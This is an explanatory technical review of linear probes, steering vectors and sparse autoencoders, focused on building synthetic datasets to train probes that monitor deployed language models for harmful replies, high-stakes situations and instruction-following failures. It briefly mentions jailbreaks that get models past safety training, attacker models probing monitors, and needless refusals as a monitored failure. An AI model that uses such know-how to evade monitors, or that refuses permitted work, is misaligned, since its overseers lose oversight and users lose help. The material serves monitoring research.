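# Linear probes as detectors and steering signals, and the cost of their training data

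## Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal numbers of a neural network to test whether they contain a given piece of information. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed probes as a general tool for studying image classifiers. They compared probes to thermometers because researchers can place them at many points in a network and take readings without changing what the network does. In large language models, probes can also detect harmful replies from a chatbot while people are using it. A probe can switch a correction on and off, or supply the correction itself as a direction in which to push the model's internal state.

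The main alternative to a linear probe is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to break the model's internal state into many separate components, each with its own detector. In practice, the choice between them depends largely on how much labelling and training each requires. A probe needs labelled examples for every new thing it should detect, while an SAE needs one large training run and no labels, though someone must then work out what its components respond to.

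### Activations and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Probing and steering experiments usually use activations from the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines this stream as the sum of the token's embedding (the vector with which it enters the model) and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output to it. Information stays in the sum unless a later layer deletes it, so an activation midway through the model contains information from earlier layers, and anything an experimenter adds there also reaches later layers.

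The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that act on it, would leave the model's behavior exactly the same, so a single coordinate has no special meaning. Probes, steering vectors and SAEs therefore all work with directions, i.e. weighted combinations of coordinates.

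### The linear probe

A probe for a single target has one weight per dimension, which together make up the vector w, and a constant b. It turns an activation x into a score, and the sigmoid function turns the score into a probability:

s = w·x + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose a probe detects whether a text contains a regular expression, a compact pattern that programmers use to match text, and that activations have three dimensions instead of several thousand. If the activation is x = (3, 1, 2), the weights are w = (1, −1, 0.5) and the bias is b = −1, the score is w·x + b = 3 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, which the sigmoid function converts to a probability of 0.88.

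Training on labelled examples sets the weights by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for an example that contains the target and −log(1 − p) for one that does not. For the activation above, the loss is 0.13 if it came from a regular expression and 2.13 if it did not, so confident mistakes dominate the total. Alain and Bengio replace the sigmoid with a softmax to handle several classes, and note that the training problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. They also caution against overfitting. A probe with very many inputs can fit accidents of its training set, which makes its readings meaningless.

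A probe that does well on new examples shows that the model's activations contain the information in a form a linear classifier can detect, but not that the model uses it.

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) describes how probes now monitor deployed models. People train them on tens to hundreds of labelled examples, nearly always conversations written by another language model, and running a probe adds almost no computation to generating text. To reach one verdict per conversation, Checkervarty's probes score each token and take a weighted average of the scores.

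The usual measure of such a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a cut-off.

Test data are out of distribution when they differ in kind from the training data, as when a probe trained on invented conversations is tested on real ones. A deployed monitor has to score real conversations, and a high AUROC on more invented conversations of the same kind is little evidence of how well it will do that.

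### The steering vector

Steering changes the activation while the model is generating text and leaves the model's weights alone. In its simplest form it adds a fixed vector v, the steering vector, multiplied by a strength α:

x becomes x + αv

Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built EasySteer, a software framework for steering, describe this as the basic operation. A positive α strengthens the concept that v represents, and a negative α suppresses it.

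Adding αv to the earlier activation, with v = (2, 0, 1) and α = −1, gives (1, 1, 1). The probe's score falls from 2 to −0.5, and its probability from 0.88 to 0.38. With α = −2, the score is −3 and the probability 0.05. The score changes by α(w·v) for any activation. Steering along (1, 1, 0) instead would leave this probe's score at 2, because w·v would be zero, but it might well change the text.

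The arithmetic therefore guarantees only a lower probe reading. An experiment on the model's output is needed to show whether it stops writing regular expressions and whether it still writes sensible code.

### The sparse autoencoder

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) motivates sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with two hypotheses. The first is that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The second is that they fit in more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. If both are right, each activation should be roughly the sum of a few directions from a very long list, and one could try to learn that list.

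The entries of the list are the SAE's latents (many papers call them features). Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced the JumpReLU SAE, a widely used version in which each latent i has an encoder direction uᵢ, a constant aᵢ, a threshold θᵢ and a decoder direction dᵢ. The encoder computes

zᵢ = uᵢ·x + aᵢ

fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ is above θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents that are active, plus a constant vector:

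x̂ = d₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training a sparse autoencoder minimises the squared distance between an activation x and its reconstruction x̂, plus λ times the number of active latents. More active latents allow a better reconstruction but increase the penalty, and λ sets the balance. Training uses no labels, only activations that the language model produces as it processes ordinary text.

The threshold fixes a problem with the older design, which used a plain ReLU and set only negative values to zero. For many latents, z is high when the concept is present and low but still somewhat positive when it is absent, so a plain ReLU produces false positives. Lowering aᵢ removes them but also makes every true activation too small. A separate threshold controls whether a latent is active without changing how strongly it activates. It also makes training harder, because the number of active latents changes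 in jumps and so provides no gradient for adjusting the thresholds. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore estimate how the average loss would change, using the values of z that fall close to a threshold.

Templeton and colleagues used the older ReLU design to train SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, roughly 65% of the latents never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

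### Encoder directions as probes without labels

An SAE latent is active when uᵢ·x + aᵢ exceeds θᵢ, or equivalently when uᵢ·x + (aᵢ − θᵢ) is above zero. A linear probe classifies an activation x as positive when w·x + b is above zero. Because the two rules have the same form, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) treats an SAE as "a set of linear probes without known labels".

A probe's weights are trained to best separate two sets of examples chosen by a person, whereas an encoder's weights are trained to help reconstruct activations from a few features. We can reasonably hope that these features correspond to things that recur in some texts and are missing from most. But the loss function doesn't specifically reward a regular-expression detector, so the encoder may learn a feature that is narrower or broader than the target.

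*Scaling Monosemanticity* partially checks a few latents that the researchers had picked for their clear meaning. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about a thousand activations of each latent by how well the text fitted the proposed description. Strong activations fitted well, but weak ones fitted less closely. For example, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. This test measures false alarms. The researchers had more trouble measuring how often a latent fails to activate on text that contains its concept, and a detector that misses many cases is of little use even if it raises few false alarms.

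A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels, but finding the right latent among thousands or millions still requires them. To find it, Jørgensen and Hansen compare the latents' activity on Stack Exchange posts with the tags that users gave those posts.

### Clamping a latent

To steer with an SAE, one usually clamps a latent, which means setting its value to a fixed number c and changing the activation to match. In the procedure that Jørgensen and Hansen follow, the SAE first encodes the activation, and the experimenter notes the error x − x̂, the part that the SAE fails to reproduce. The experimenter then replaces f with c, runs the decoder, and adds the error back. Without that last step the model would lose everything that the SAE misses, which in the Claude 3 Sonnet case could be up to a third of the variance. With it, every term cancels except the one for the clamped latent:

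x becomes x + (c − f)d

Clamping is thus a form of steering in which the decoder direction d is the steering vector and the strength, c − f, varies from token to token. (The encoder direction would be the wrong thing to add, since its work is to tell the concept apart from everything else in the activation.)

Clamping a latent to zero (c = 0) changes the activation to x − fd. Suppose a latent uses the earlier probe's weights and constant in its encoder, and has a threshold of 1.5 and the decoder direction (1, 0, 0.5). On the activation (3, 1, 2) its value is 2, and clamping it to zero gives (1, 1, 1), the same result as the steering vector with α = −1. On another token, z is 1.2, which is below the threshold. There f is already zero and clamping changes nothing, so no separate rule is needed to decide when to intervene.

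A positive c has a different effect because it acts on every token. The clamp adds the full cd where the latent is inactive, and adds or subtracts enough of d to bring the activation to c where the latent is already active. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, clamping the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum value led the model to describe itself as the bridge, in reply to a prompt on which the latent had been inactive.

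The value of c can also be negative, and may need to be when the aim is to remove something. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) clamped latents to a negative value only at tokens where they were active, and otherwise left the activation unchanged. In one example, they gave the small model gemma-2b-it a multiple-choice biology question. With one relevant latent clamped to zero, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. With the latent clamped to around −18 to −20, it gave a wrong answer with the same confidence. One question is weak evidence, but they also concluded more generally that setting latents to zero did not work for removing knowledge.

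### Detector, gate and source of the push

A probe can do three separate jobs. As a detector it produces a score for a log or a human reviewer, and the text stays as it was. As a gate, its score decides whether an intervention happens at all, which Xu and colleagues write as a condition C that must hold before the activation changes; steering of this kind is conditional steering. As a source of a steering vector, the probe lends its own weights w as the direction of the push. (The same labelled examples also yield a simpler candidate, the mean difference, which is the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones.)

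Separate components can handle detection, gating and steering. A probe can gate a push along an SAE's decoder direction, or an SAE latent can trigger a steering vector derived from labelled data. Errors in each role also have different effects. A false alarm from a detector wastes a reviewer's time, while one from a gate alters a reply that was fine. A bad steering vector can spoil the text even when the gate was right.

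A task at the company Benchify illustrates the trade-off between labelling data and training without labels. Benchify used language models to write fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to find failures, and it needed those tests to contain no regular expressions. According to *Sam Marks's Shortform*, the company had already tried better prompts and a second model that rewrote the answers, and had given up on both. Training a probe for regular expressions requires a dataset that isolates their use from everything else that varies between pieces of code. Marks thought such a dataset was more "tricky and annoying" to make than impossible in principle, and suspected that someone skilled at generating synthetic data could do it.

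Tilde Research's *sieve_coding* is a set of SAEs for the open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. According to its model card, training used one billion tokens of unlabelled, code-related text and took around nine hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. This is a small training run, partly because the SAEs have a narrow scope, and the card advises against using them for general purposes. Another target that concerns Python code may need no new training run, but a target such as medical advice would need a new SAE unless somebody has already trained a general one for the model.

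## Writing and labelling the training examples

Half of a probe's training examples contain the target and half do not. Ideally the halves differ in nothing else, because training will use any difference that helps to separate them. If all the examples with the target are about medicine and all the others are about sport, the probe may detect medicine instead. Most of the effort in building a dataset goes into finding and removing such differences.

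### Defining the target and its near misses

Labelling starts with a definition that settles borderline cases. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They kept the label "harmful" on a prompt even when it included a jailbreak (text that gets a model past its safety training) that stopped the model from refusing. Without that rule, a labeller might have recorded whether the model refused, which is a different target. For high-stakes situations, Checkervarty reuses GPT-4o's ratings from earlier work, labelling conversations rated 8 or more as positive and 3 or less as negative, and discarding the rest. This gives cleaner labels, but the test scores then don't measure how a probe handles conversations with ratings in between.

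Suppose a probe is meant to detect when a model writing Python is about to write a regular expression. One workable definition is that the statement it is writing will contain a pattern for Python's `re` module or for a function built on it. This excludes comments about regular expressions and file-name wildcards such as `*.json`.

Now a user asks for a test that every generated order number has the form AB-1234. This reply is a positive:

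```
import re
for s in samples:
    assert re.fullmatch(r"[A-Z]{2}-\d{4}", s)
```

An easy negative comes from an unrelated request, such as a test for a sorting function:

```
assert sort_items(items) == sorted(items)
```

A hard negative resembles the positives in everything but the target. This one answers the same request as the positive and begins with the same text:

```
import re
for s in samples:
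    assert len(s) == 7 and s[:2].isupper() and s[2] == "-" and s[3:].isdigit()
```

With only easy negatives, a probe could succeed by detecting the `re` import, or code that checks strings. The hard negative has both, so neither feature distinguishes it from a positive. Another hard negative is `Path("data").glob("order_[0-9]*.json")`, whose brackets and asterisk look like a regular expression, but Python treats them as a file-name wildcard. Hard positives contain the target without looking like it. For example, `names.str.contains("cat")` in the data library pandas interprets "cat" as a regular expression by default.

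Smith and colleagues made some of their hard negatives by leaving a harmful request in the prompt and changing what the user asks the model to do with it. In one version, the user only asks how many words the request contains. In another, the request is one item in a numbered list of otherwise harmless instructions, and the user tells the model to ignore that item.

### Where the examples come from

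Existing collections of text have the variety of real use, but the positives and negatives often come from different collections. Smith and colleagues took harmful prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. They looked at the SAE latents whose average activity differed most between the two sets. One of the latents that best separated them seemed to respond to question marks, because only Alpaca contained questions. The sets also differed in other formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets, so the team made the formatting uniform before training the probes it reports on.

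They doubt that they would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone, without reading through the data, but they think simpler methods could have worked. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) give evidence for this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* In a dataset of human and ChatGPT-3.5 writing, they found an SAE latent that separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They then ran a logistic regression probe, trained on the same dataset, over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text. It scored punctuation highest, so the problem can be found without an SAE. Anyone with a trained probe can easily repeat this check. SAEs retain some advantage, since separate latents can show several cues while a single probe shows only its strongest, and many latents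 already have published descriptions.

Having another language model write both classes removes the differences that arise when they come from separate collections, and it lets the researcher control topic, length and format. But the instructions for the two classes can introduce new differences. For example, *Curveball Steering* (2026) describes 10,000 training examples per attribute, for which a model wrote a neutral and a trait-heavy reply to each prompt. The neutral reply had to be formal and free of embellishment, while the trait-heavy reply had to signal the trait strongly. A direction derived from this data could therefore capture informality and embellishment as well as the trait.

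Using the monitored model's own replies keeps the author the same across positive and negative examples, and trains the probe on the kind of text it will read in use. However, if the model rarely misbehaves, it is hard to collect enough positive examples.

Contrastive pairs control for topic. Both members share a prompt, and only the reply differs. In Checkervarty's tests for harmful replies, for instance, a moral dilemma becomes a user's message, and each of two replies recommends one of the possible actions. A probe that responded only to the topic would give both replies the same score, so its AUROC would be exactly 0.5. Pairs also help with the mean difference. If the activation for a positive is roughly tᵢ + g, where tᵢ comes from the prompt and g from the target, and the activation for its partner is roughly tᵢ, then

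mean difference with pairs = g

mean difference without pairs = g + (average t of the positives − average t of the negatives)

The second term shrinks as the dataset grows if both classes draw on the same topics, but otherwise it remains no matter how many examples are added.

Using the same prompt for both replies does not remove cues in the replies themselves. Some of Checkervarty's pairs contrast a harmful reply with a templated refusal, and a probe could separate those by detecting the template. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) describes a stricter design for personality traits, with 200 pairs per trait whose sentences match in length, topic and syntax. Looser pairs are also common. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), the example pair for formality contrasts a request for a professional email about quarterly performance with a request for a text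 message to a friend about the quarter. These requests differ in medium and audience as well as formality, and the mean difference does not separate the effects of the three.

Length needs particular care when a detector scores a text by its highest token score. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of producing a false alarm, independently of the others. A 100-token reply has about a 10% chance of producing at least one, and a 1,000-token reply about 63%. If the positives are longer than the negatives, the extra length makes the detector look more accurate than it is.

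### From a concept description to a dataset

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, automated the writing of examples for a benchmark of detection and steering methods. Their procedure starts from a short description of a concept:

1. GPT-4o-mini decides whether the concept belongs to text, code or mathematics.
2. For the positives, the researchers draw instructions of that genre at random from a pool. GPT-4o-mini answers each one and works the concept in, even at some cost to coherence, while trying to avoid words from the description.
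3. For the negatives, they draw instructions from all three genres (70% text, 15% code and 15% mathematics). The model that they plan to steer answers these without further guidance, and all concepts share the results.
4. For the test set only, they add hard negatives. GPT-4o-mini lists words related to the concept, looks for an unrelated second meaning of one of them, and writes a reply that uses the word in that sense. For a concept about places to deposit money, such a reply might mention the bank of a river.

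Each concept gets 144 training examples. Wu and colleagues put the cost at under $0.00006 per example and about $0.008 per concept, at late 2024 and early 2025 prices. These figures cover the text but not any checking by people.

These savings can lead a probe to learn the wrong distinction. GPT-4o-mini writes the positives and a Gemma 2 model writes the negatives, so a probe may partly learn to tell the two models' writing apart. Genre is a worse problem for a target like regular expressions. All 72 positives would be code, but only about 11 of the 72 negatives would be, so a probe that detects code in general would do well on the training set. Hard negatives might have discouraged this, but they appear only in the test set.

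Wu and colleagues compared a linear probe with a classifier trained only on word counts. The probe reached an average AUROC of 0.940 and the classifier 0.914. They explain that the classifier exploits statistical biases in text written by language models. This baseline is worth running on any synthetic dataset, because when it scores close to the probe, the result on that test set is not evidence that the probe detects anything more than vocabulary.

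### From a trait description to contrasting prompts

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. Their pipeline needs only a description of the trait, and several later papers reuse it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies it to 240 traits. For each trait, a frontier model writes five pairs of system prompts (instructions given before the conversation), with one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. The model under study then produces 2,400 replies under each type of prompt. A scoring system rates how strongly each reply shows the trait, from 0 to 100, and the researchers keep only traits with at least ten pairs whose scores differ by 50 points or more. The trait vector is the mean difference over all the tokens in the replies.

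In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 is given only the name of a trait and writes a one-sentence description, the five pairs of instructions and a scoring rubric. The model under study then answers a fixed pool of 240 questions, which range from ethics to technical explanation so that no single subject dominates the activations. The number of questions varies a lot between papers. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses 20, and *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses 40, with three replies to each. The latter also has GPT-4.1-mini rate the replies for both coherence and the trait.

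This design combines two of the controls above, since the same model answers the same questions in both sets of examples. The sets differ in the system prompt as well as the trait. If the prompt stays in the context while the researchers record activations, the mean difference may partly reflect the instruction to be sycophantic, which will be absent when a model is sycophantic without being told to be.

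The pipeline also depends on the model role-playing the trait when prompted. *Anatomy of Post-Training* discards replies that fail the rubric, but uses the unfiltered set if fewer than five remain on either side. This happened only for the trait "evil", presumably because the model would seldom play an evil character. "Evil" therefore had the least reliable data, although traits like it are among those a safety monitor most needs to detect.

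### How the writing method affects generalisation

In *The impact of off-policy training data on probe generalisation*, Kirch, Dower and colleagues (2026) studied how well probes generalise when trained on text that the monitored model did not write. Checkervarty reports their finding that the effect of the generation strategy "varies greatly by behaviour". The strategy matters most for behaviours defined by the intent behind a reply, and less for those defined by its surface form. They also concluded that closing a gap between domains may require much more diverse training data.

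Checkervarty's experiments show a similar pattern. Four language models wrote training conversations for three targets: high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Each model wrote from both a short prompt, which gave a definition and one contrasting example, and a longer prompt, which also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. The probes read activations from Gemma-3-27B-IT. Each cell below gives the average AUROC for probes trained on 590 examples, first with the short prompt and then with the long one.

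| Model that wrote the examples | High-stakes | Harmful | Follows instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.842 → 0.948 | 0.891 → 0.857 | 0.712 → 0.879 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.900 → 0.928 | 0.894 → 0.907 | 0.789 → 0.932 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.878 → 0.926 | 0.871 → 0.896 | 0.665 → 0.841 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B | 0.887 → 0.931 | 0.892 → 0.905 | 0.680 → 0.710 |

The longer prompt hardly changed the results for harmful replies, and with Llama it made them worse. For instruction following, it raised scores by 0.14 or more with three of the four models. One likely reason is that failures to follow an instruction have no common vocabulary. The test sets include needless refusals, answers that contradict a supplied document and answers carried over from an earlier turn, and a model given only a definition may not generate examples of all of these. Probes trained on examples from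 the test distributions themselves scored about 0.98 for every target, so the activations contain the information and the shortfall comes from the synthetic data.

The table also shows that the best writer for one target may be a poor choice for another. Llama's long-prompt data gave the best probes for high-stakes situations and the worst for harmful replies. *PERSONA* (2026) found that the choice of writer mattered less when steering LLaMA-3-8B, with another model writing only the contrasting system prompts. Using larger models to write those prompts improved results on a personality benchmark only slightly. That experiment measured steering rather than detection, so the two results don't conflict.

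Checkervarty also tried an automated search for hard examples, in which attacker models and a judge ran ten rounds against each probe. This improved on the starting probes by 0.12 for instruction following, 0.05 for high-stakes situations and less than 0.01 for harmful replies. None of the final probes scored higher than the best probe from ordinary prompting.

### Labels for conversations and labels for tokens

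So far each label has applied to a whole conversation, but a probe reads activations token by token, so training has to connect the two. Wu and colleagues give every token the label of the example that contains it. Checkervarty labels only the conversation and trains the probe together with the weights used to average its token scores, so training can give more weight to informative tokens.

Copying the label to every token is simple, but it favours incidental cues. Suppose a positive reply has 100 tokens and the regular expression takes up 10 of them. If the expression adds g to the activations of its own tokens, and some difference in style adds s to all 100, then

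mean difference = s + 0.1g

The style difference counts at full strength, while the target counts at a tenth of its strength. This is less of a problem for a trait such as politeness, which can be present in most of a reply.

One label per conversation may be enough for a monitor that reviews finished conversations. But steering has to act while the model is still writing, using only the tokens so far. If the aim is to stop the model from writing a regular expression, a high probe score after the closing quotation mark comes too late. The training labels should therefore mark the tokens just before the expression. One can leave the expression's own tokens out of training so that the probe doesn't learn to detect regular expressions already in progress.

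The earlier positive and hard negative share a prompt and every token up to and including `assert`. A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so their activations are identical up to that point. Copying each example's label to all its tokens would label these activations positive in one example and negative in the other, and no probe can fit both.

One solution is to label the shared beginning with a probability. The monitored model continues the text from `assert` many times, and the label q is the share of continuations in which the statement contains a regular expression. If 15 out of 20 do, q is 0.75. The cross-entropy loss for a fractional label is

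−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

and it is smallest when p = q. The probe then learns to estimate how likely a regular expression is from here on. This works only with the monitored model's own continuations, because another model might solve the same task differently. It is also expensive, since every labelled position needs its own batch of continuations.

### Filtering and holding out test data

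Labels contain errors whatever their source. CoLA is an established dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. When Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 of its sentences, the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. An earlier check with native speakers had found 13% disagreement, so some of the 25% may be the models' mistakes. An SAE latent and an ordinary logistic regression probe had both revealed the problem by correctly classifying as ungrammatical many sentences that were labelled grammatical. Reading the examples on which a probe and its labels disagree is an easy way to find labelling mistakes.

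For the instruction-following test sets, Checkervarty kept a pair only if GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both agreed with the intended label on each reply. The harmful-reply sets also had to pass two model judgements, and 30–40% of the samples for these two targets were checked by hand. The method in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) is riskier because it uses the same kind of judge to prepare the paired data and to grade the steered replies, so an error in how the judge identifies a trait could go unnoticed at both stages. The judge's scores had agreed well with human ratings, but only for evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

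Test data must not overlap with the training data. Checkervarty searched for exact and near duplicates between the generated conversations and the test sets and found none. Both members of a contrastive pair should go on the same side of the split, because otherwise the probe will be tested on a prompt that was also in its training data.

At least one test set should also be out of distribution, which a random split cannot provide. Smith and colleagues trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with prompts altered in ways not found in the training set. Four jailbreaks appeared in training and two others in the test. For the hard negatives, the training set had the word-counting and ignore-this-item prompts, while the test set had prompts that asked the model to repeat a harmful text in capitals or list synonyms for its key words. Where jailbreaks varied in strength,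 the team trained on the weaker ones to make the test harder. A regular-expression probe could be tested similarly by training it on Python and holding out JavaScript, where a pattern can be written between two slashes with no import or function call before it.

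## How many examples a probe needs and what they cost

A probe has enough training examples when adding more no longer raises its score on test data from other sources. Around a hundred synthetic conversations are enough for some targets, but 590 are too few for others. The number needed depends mostly on whether examples of one kind of conversation also help the probe with other kinds. In both cases, the conversations cost only a few dollars to generate. Most of the expense is the labor of defining the target and checking labels, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) removes only part of that labor.

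### Learning curves for three targets

Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic examples, usually with eight random draws at each size, to find where the scores level off. The targets, writing models and prompts are the ones in the table in the previous section. There were fourteen test sets with 6,462 conversations in total: four sets for high-stakes situations, four for harmful replies and six for instruction following. These are the AUROCs on Gemma-3-27B-IT with the longer prompt, averaged over the four writing models:

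| Training examples | 10 | 30 | 80 | 170 | 350 | 590 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Harmful | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Follows instruction | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Going from 80 examples to 590 adds at most 0.03 for high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and 0.13 for instruction following. Checkervarty defines the saturation point as the smallest size after which no doubling of the data adds more than 0.01. That point was 110–170 examples for high-stakes situations and 110–350 for harmful replies. For instruction following, two of the four curves saturated at 350 and the other two were still rising at 590. Random variation between draws can move a saturation point by about one step on the list of sizes.

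Checkervarty repeated the experiment on Qwen3-8B, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. High-stakes probes again needed the fewest examples and instruction-following probes the most, but ten of the eighteen learning curves on these smaller models were still rising at 590 examples. An instruction-following probe hardly worked on the smallest model's activations. The order also held when the probes were trained on real conversations from the same sources as the test sets. An instruction-following probe scored 0.79 with 80 real examples and 0.97 with 300.

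Extra synthetic data can make a probe worse. When Llama wrote the examples using the short prompt, instruction-following probes peaked at 0.78 with 80 examples and fell to 0.71 with 590. Perhaps the larger sets led the probes to learn more patterns specific to Llama's writing.

These counts also leave out some labelled data. Checkervarty stopped training the probe when its score on a separate development set no longer improved. The development sets held 1,908 conversations for high-stakes situations, 290 for harmful replies and 404 for instruction following, all from the same sources as the test sets. A developer with only 80 synthetic examples would need another way to decide when to stop, and might get a worse probe.

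### The half-gain size

Saturation points can fall only on the sizes that Checkervarty tried, so the study also fits a smooth function to each learning curve:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

A(n) is the AUROC after n examples, L is the value where the curve starts, U is the value it approaches, and k sets how steeply it rises. The half-gain size, m, is the number of examples at which A(n) is halfway between L and U, because the term (n/m)^(−k) equals 1 when n = m. The median half-gain size was 22 for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction following.

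For example, when k = 1, the share of the gain already made after n examples is n/(n + m). With 80 examples, that share is 80/102 = 78% if m = 22 and 80/244 = 33% if m = 164. Reaching 90% takes 9m examples, or 198 in the first case and 1,476 in the second. When k = 2, the curve is steeper and reaching 90% takes only 3m examples.

Individual half-gain sizes are much less certain than these medians suggest. For a third of the usable curves, the 95% interval for m spans more than a factor of ten. The median of 164 also covers only the cases where training worked, because Checkervarty excluded 68 flat curves. Of these, 49 came from instruction-following sets on which the probe never rose above chance.

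The test set accounts for 42–45% of the variation in log m, mainly because of the target it belongs to. The probe model, the writing model and the prompt together account for under 10%, and about half of the variation is unexplained. Within instruction following, however, the writing model matters about as much as the test set. For a demanding target, it's worth trying more than one writing model before paying for a large dataset.

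A curve may also level off at too low a score. More examples of the same kind won't fix that, so rewriting the prompt used to generate them is a better use of time. For each of six test sets, Checkervarty had Claude Opus 5 read the data and write five prompts for generating examples. Prompts for the same test set led to final AUROCs up to 0.23 apart, but the prompts that kept to the test set's kind of conversation had half-gain sizes within a factor of about 1.2 of each other.

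### Whether one kind of conversation covers another

Instruction following has six test sets and the other targets have four, so one might suspect that it needs more data only because it covers more kinds of conversation. To check this, Checkervarty tagged every training example with the test set whose kind of conversation it represented. For each test set there were then three training sets: examples of its own kind, the full mixture, and the mixture without its own kind. Three measures compare them:

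- R is the half-gain size with the mixture divided by the half-gain size with own-kind examples. It is 1 if the kinds are interchangeable. If only own-kind examples help, it is about K, the number of kinds, because only one example in K is then useful.
- G is the gain in AUROC from the mixture without own-kind examples, as a share of the gain from the full mixture.
- T is the transfer score, the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on examples of the other kinds.

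Each cell below gives the median for generated examples and then for real ones.

| Target | Half-gain size, own kind | Half-gain size, mixture | R | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 7 / 12 | 8 / 16 | 1.2 / 1.5 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.98 / 0.87 |
| Harmful | 7 / 9 | 18 / 20 | 2.1 / 2.5 | 0.90 / 0.76 | 0.86 / 0.75 |
| Follows instruction | 11 / 17 | 117 / 75 | 5.3 / 4.7 | 0.67 / 0.51 | 0.80 / 0.59 |

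Probes learn all three targets at a similar rate from examples of a single kind, though the targets differ in how much examples of other kinds help. An example about a risky operation helps a probe recognise that issuing a tornado warning is also high-stakes. But a probe that Checkervarty trained on real examples of needless refusals performed near chance on every other kind of failure to follow instructions, such as contradicting a supplied document. On a log scale, this lack of transfer accounts for 79% of the gap in half-gain size between instruction following and the other two targets on generated examples, and 66% on real ones.

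This qualifies the usual advice to prefer many kinds of data over many examples of each kind. It makes sense to include every kind for any target, but only some targets also need a separate supply of examples for each kind.

A developer can measure transfer without any real conversations:

1. List the K kinds of conversation that the target covers, and generate positives and negatives for each, recording the kind.
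2. Train a probe on one kind and measure its AUROC on the others. Repeat this for every kind and take the median as T.
3. Estimate R with the formula R ≈ 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T).
4. Multiply R by the half-gain size for one kind, which was 7 to 17 in Checkervarty's experiments.

R falls linearly from K when transfer is at chance (T = 0.5) to 1 when transfer is perfect (T = 1). Suppose a regular-expression probe must cover four kinds of request (K = 4): checking formats, searching logs, filtering tables and splitting strings. With 10 examples per kind as the basis, the half-gain size is 16 if T is 0.9 (R = 1.6) and 34 if T is 0.6 (R = 3.4). With k = 1, reaching 90% of the gain would take 144 examples in the first case and 306 in the second.

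The estimate of R was within a factor of two of the measured value on twelve of fourteen test sets with real examples, but on only eight of thirteen with generated ones. The errors are worst where the budget matters most, as in instruction following, where the generated data give an estimate of 3.0 × 11 = 33 examples but the measured half-gain size is 117. Real examples give an estimate of 5.1 × 17 = 87, compared with a measured 75. For all three targets, transfer was higher between generated kinds than between real kinds, possibly because text from one model has a common style. A developer who relies on generated data will therefore tend to budget too little. T is better suited to ranking targets by how much data they need than to setting a budget. Even Checkervarty's generated-data version used the real development sets to decide when to stop training, so a test without any real data is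 still needed.

Checkervarty tried 118 shortcuts for predicting the half-gain size from the activations and other properties of the test sets, but none predicted it better than the target's average alone.

### Adding examples from real use

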